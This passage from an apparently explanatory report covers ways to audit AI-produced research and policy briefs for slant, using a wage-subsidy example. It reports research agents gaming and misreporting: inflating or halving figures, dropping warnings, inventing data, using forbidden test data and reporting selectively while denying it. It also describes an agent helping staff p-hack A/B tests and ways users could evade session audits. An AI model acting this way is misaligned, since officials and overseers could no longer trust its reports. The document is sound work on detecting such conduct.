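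AI auditors also do badly with a report alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave an AI classifier papers written by two automated research systems and asked whether each contained a particular flaw, which half of the papers did. The classifier was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. It flagged selective reporting in 32% of the papers that had it and 25% of those that didn't.

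*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditor on 50 claims from a research system's report, 25 of which had been altered to make the results look better. With the report alone, the auditor, running on GPT-5.6-Sol, had an F1 score of 0.27. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.67.

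### With the sources

The sources here are the published studies and the pilot's raw records. An auditor who runs a fresh search finds the ten studies the system left out, nine of them unfavourable. If the system had picked 20 of the 30 studies at random, it would have included so few unfavourable ones only about once in 7,500 tries.

An auditor can find the 80 dropped people if she starts from the raw records instead of the system's cleaned file. She can also rerun the analysis with the rejected applicants as the comparison group, which cuts the effect from 11.9 to 7.9 points. The rerun shows that the brief's estimate is high, but not whether the system tried both comparisons and kept the one with the larger effect.

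The labels are harder to check. Only 40 of the remaining 1,920 are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about four errors, perhaps three favouring the subsidy and one against it, which is no evidence of slant. If she checks all 80 borderline cases instead, she finds 30 errors favouring the subsidy and 10 against it, a split that would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

An auditor with the sources can find all five slants, but she has to repeat much of the system's work. Other AI models or a critic could do some of that work from the same sources, though they might accept the same labels.

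### With the work record

The work record contains the system's prompts, searches, code, discarded analyses and drafts. It can save the auditor much of this work, because she can go straight to the line of code that dropped the 80 people.

The auditor in the experiment by Queen and colleagues scored 0.965 with the full record, up from 0.27. The classifier that Luo and colleagues tested also improved when it had the logs and code, reaching 74% accuracy. It found 78.3% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound papers. It ran on an older model and had to judge methods, which is harder than matching altered claims to recorded results.

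Queen and colleagues also gave eight human reviewers an hour each to find errors in a paper, including some the researchers had inserted. Four reviewers had the paper and code, and one of their 21 findings matched an inserted error. The other four also had the work record and an AI agent to search it, and 14 of their 33 findings matched. Their other 19 findings might be real errors that nobody planted or false alarms. The groups are tiny, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the record from that of the agent.

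The record is most useful when someone has organised it. Queen and colleagues found that auditors did better with records from their own system, which saves each step with a summary, than with records from two other systems. In one of those, a report had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits noticed because the relevant summary just pointed to another file. In the other, all three audits missed that the report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model. The evidence was in the logs but scattered across experiments. Similarly, an auditor could easily miss that qualifiers had been removed from the wage-subsidy brief.

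A good record also makes repair easier. When an audit showed that Queen and colleagues' system had downloaded forbidden test data, they restored the version saved before the download and reran the work from there.

An auditor can tell that some figures are too favourable only by checking them against the system's records. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which GPT-5 mini put the energy use of a slimmed-down neural network at about 596 picojoules. The figure in the agent's saved results was 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved it in the report, based on an assumption that its code never tested.

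But a record can be incomplete. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), expert annotators set aside 431 of 1,674 failed searches by AI agents. Some had damaged or truncated logs, and in others the decisive evidence was never logged. Likewise, the wage-subsidy record may include studies the system found and rejected, but not those its search never returned.

The reasons an agent gives in its record are weaker evidence than its code and results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites research showing that models' stated reasoning may not reflect how they reached an answer. *Inference after coding agents* found that agents are sometimes highly selective about results while claiming not to be.

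A slant can be hard to detect even when an agent gives honest reasons for its choices. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, two agents with opposite beliefs about immigration found nearly the same negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated them as a consistent result, while the pro-immigration agent suspected differences between countries and added controls. Either response would look sensible to someone who read only one log. The transcript auditor that Bertran and colleagues used had the same difficulty. It rejected 21% of runs whose prompt called the hypothesis implausible and 22% of those whose prompt called it plausible.

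### With the system itself

An auditor who runs the system learns what it tends to do, which may differ from what it did in this brief. She can give it pilot records with missing payroll data or case notes about zero-hours contracts and see whether the same slants appear. Replaying the original task would expose the choice of comparison group only if that choice depended on the results.

Luo and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the research system The AI Scientist v2. They gave it sets of five finished experiments and swapped the final test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best final score. The system should have ignored the final scores when choosing which experiment to report. After the swap, it chose the experiment with the worst training results 49% of the time, up from 0%.

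In another test they corrupted 20 or 30% of a dataset's labels, so no sound method should score much above 80 or 70%, respectively. In four runs the system reported 97 to 100%. Because they knew how many labels were corrupted, they could tell that these scores were wrong. The code and logs showed that the system had often used only part of the data or made up its own.

An auditor who tests a system only from outside will leave some inputs untested, however many tests they run. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that querying a model can't efficiently cover all possible inputs.

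An auditor doesn't need access to the model's weights to detect any of the five slants, although the weights and training data might help the developer find a cause. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only black-box access, while internal teams may see everything. A ministry is better placed than most outsiders because it can make keeping and handing over the logs a condition of the supplier's contract.

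The table gives a judgement of how well each method would work on the wage-subsidy brief. "Catches" means the method would show the slant and its direction, and "suggests" means it would give the auditor a reason to look further.

| Method | Access needed | Studies left out | Records dropped | Borderline labels | Favourable specification | Qualifiers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the finished numbers | Brief | Suggests | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
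| Fresh search and remeasured sample | Brief, studies, raw records | Catches | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| Rerun with other specifications | Brief, raw records | Misses | Catches | Misses | Catches | Suggests |
| Replay | System, prompt, data | Misses | Only if the choice depended on results | Misses | Only if the choice depended on results | Misses |
| Several other models | Brief, studies, raw records | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Misses |
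| Opponent with its own search | Brief, studies, raw records | Catches | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Catches |
| Known inputs | System | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests |
| Reading the work record | Brief, work record | Suggests | Catches | Suggests | Catches | Catches |

No single method catches all five slants, but an auditor who runs a fresh search, remeasures a sample and reads the work record would catch them all without access to the system.

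### Fixing the analysis before the model exists

A work record is easier to audit if it starts with a plan, because the auditor can then look for departures from it. Researchers often preregister a study by publishing the plan before they collect data. Preregistration gives little protection when an AI model does the measuring, because the texts and the model already exist, and someone can try many prompts and then register the one that gave the desired answer.

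*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a way around this. The researcher settles the procedure on current models and registers it with a list of eligible future models. She then runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model released. She can't have tuned her prompt to that model because it didn't exist when she registered the procedure.

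They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the answer was presumably none. The second was how often the second of two days in a food diary was lower in calories, and the answer was about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a result as false if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

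When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). In the researchers' own preregistered run, six of seven false results disappeared on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. The next model also detected real effects about as well as a repeat run on the same model.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so a combination that crossed the threshold by luck would fail to cross it again about 69% of the time, close to the measured 72.7%. The comparison is rough because every model judged the same 100 diary pairs, but it suggests that many of the blocked results were flukes. Blocking flukes is useful, but a prompt that reliably pushes models in one direction is harder to block. One prompt with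 worked examples crossed the threshold on four successive releases.

A user could exploit this by registering the combination that has worked on the most models. Thomas and colleagues tried that strategy, and another that picked the combination with the highest rate of false results on the latest model. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of false results. When they restricted the list to a single developer's models, it blocked at least 50%, though this figure is based on few cases.

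A user could also register many plans privately and report only the one that succeeded. If each plan independently had a 27% chance of carrying over, at least one of five would carry over about 79% of the time. A ministry can prevent this by keeping a single register that the auditor can read.

For the wage subsidy, the plan would fix which studies are eligible, how to treat missing payroll records and zero-hours contracts, which comparison group to use and what result would count as support. An official who already knew the pilot data could still write favourable rules. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) suggests holding back some data until the analysis has been chosen, and calls this a guardrail rather than a full cure. Data from a district that nobody had analysed would test whether the 12-point effect appears there too, but the same bad rule for missing records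 could also inflate that estimate.

Planning also has drawbacks. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, which many ministries could accept. *Inference after coding agents* objects that specifying everything in advance gives up the flexibility that makes agents useful. A reasonable compromise is to let the system explore freely and specify in advance only the analysis that will support the decision.

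### Auditing sessions for searches after significance

A company can also check completed sessions for signs that someone searched for a favourable result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, Meta, November 2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff analyse A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

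One user asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Checking many periods raises the chance of a false positive, as does trying several wordings of a prompt. An official who asks for any district where the wage subsidy worked creates the same problem.

Meta now audits completed sessions for three practices: searching across measures or time periods for a significant result, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending an experiment after seeing the results. Staff may search anywhere when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. Honest investigations also try many things, so an audit that flagged every search would mostly produce false alarms.

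Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions the audit flagged or how often it was right. Their paper is good evidence that such searches happen, but it doesn't show that the audit catches them.

A user might avoid detection by presenting the search as a quality check. One user asked the agent to find valid reasons for removing a date whose removal would make the result significant. A more careful user would leave out the part about significance, divide the search among several sessions or do it with another tool. Auditors can make such evasion harder by grouping sessions by dataset and question instead of reading each session separately.

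A system can also produce slant without any search. Meta's agent chooses which procedures to run, but fixed code calculates every figure in its results, which prevents invented numbers. But if that code dropped everyone with a missing payroll record, every session would contain the same slant, and an audit for searches would find nothing.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a ministry tests 1,000 briefs, of which 20 are slanted. The test catches 80% of slanted briefs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It therefore flags 16 slanted briefs and 49 sound ones, and the share of flags that are right is

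16 / (16 + 49) = 25%

The test is still useful, because the ministry can find 16 of the 20 slanted briefs by examining 65 instead of 1,000.

Real tests may do worse. At the rates Luo and colleagues measured for a paper with logs and code, the ministry would flag about 16 slanted briefs and 294 sound ones, so only 5% of its flags would be right. With the paper alone, about 2% would be right, the same as picking briefs at random.

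The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common slant is. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), AI research agents fabricated or misrepresented something in 34.2% of 231 runs, on tasks that put them under pressure to do so. If slant were equally common in the 1,000 briefs, 342 would be slanted. The ministry's test would flag 274 of those and 33 sound briefs, so 89% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the rate for government briefs, so a ministry should estimate it by examining a random sample in full.

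#### A second test

The ministry could run a second test with the same error rates on the 65 flagged briefs. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second flags 80% of the 16 slanted briefs and 5% of the 49 sound ones, or about 12.8 slanted briefs and 2.5 sound ones. So 84% of the briefs flagged by both tests are slanted. But requiring both flags misses about seven of the 20 slanted briefs, up from four with the first test alone.

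If both tests make the same mistakes, the second flags all 65 briefs again and the ministry learns nothing. In an intermediate case, the second test wrongly flags 40% of the 49 sound briefs. About 20 sound briefs then remain flagged alongside the 12.8 slanted ones, so only 39% of flags are right.

Tests tend to share errors when they rely on the same evidence. A sound brief on a scheme that works might cite 17 favourable studies and 3 unfavourable ones. A test for selection and an AI reader could both flag it as slanted because of that split, whereas a fresh search for studies would clear it. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an automated audit of research sessions in which a finding counts only if an analyst and a verifier agree. The verifier can remove careless accusations, but both work from the same session record, so a gap in that record could mislead both.

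### Pooling many briefs

A lean can also be too small to show up in any single brief. Suppose an auditor remeasures some figures from every brief, calculates the mean signed error for each and divides it by its standard error. Briefs on different subjects then share a scale, on which a brief with no slant has an expected value of zero. For k independent briefs,

pooled z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

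If the system leans by 0.3 standard errors in every brief, a test at the 5% level on one brief detects the lean about 6% of the time. With 100 briefs, the expected pooled z is 0.3 × 10, or 3, and the test detects the lean about 85% of the time.

The sign of each error needs to mean the same thing across subjects, such as whether the error favours expanding a government programme. Even then, an auditor who looks only at a single average can miss a system that tells each official what he wants to hear. Miao and colleagues found the gap between their agents because they sorted the reports by the belief in the prompt. To do the same, a ministry has to keep its officials' prompts.

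Pooling also magnifies any slant in the reference, and briefs that share subjects or sources provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

A lean found by pooling many briefs doesn't show which of them misled anyone. With a lean of 0.3 standard errors, about 38% of the briefs would still appear to err in the opposite direction by chance. The ministry would have to correct the system and then recheck the briefs in which a small shift could have changed the decision.
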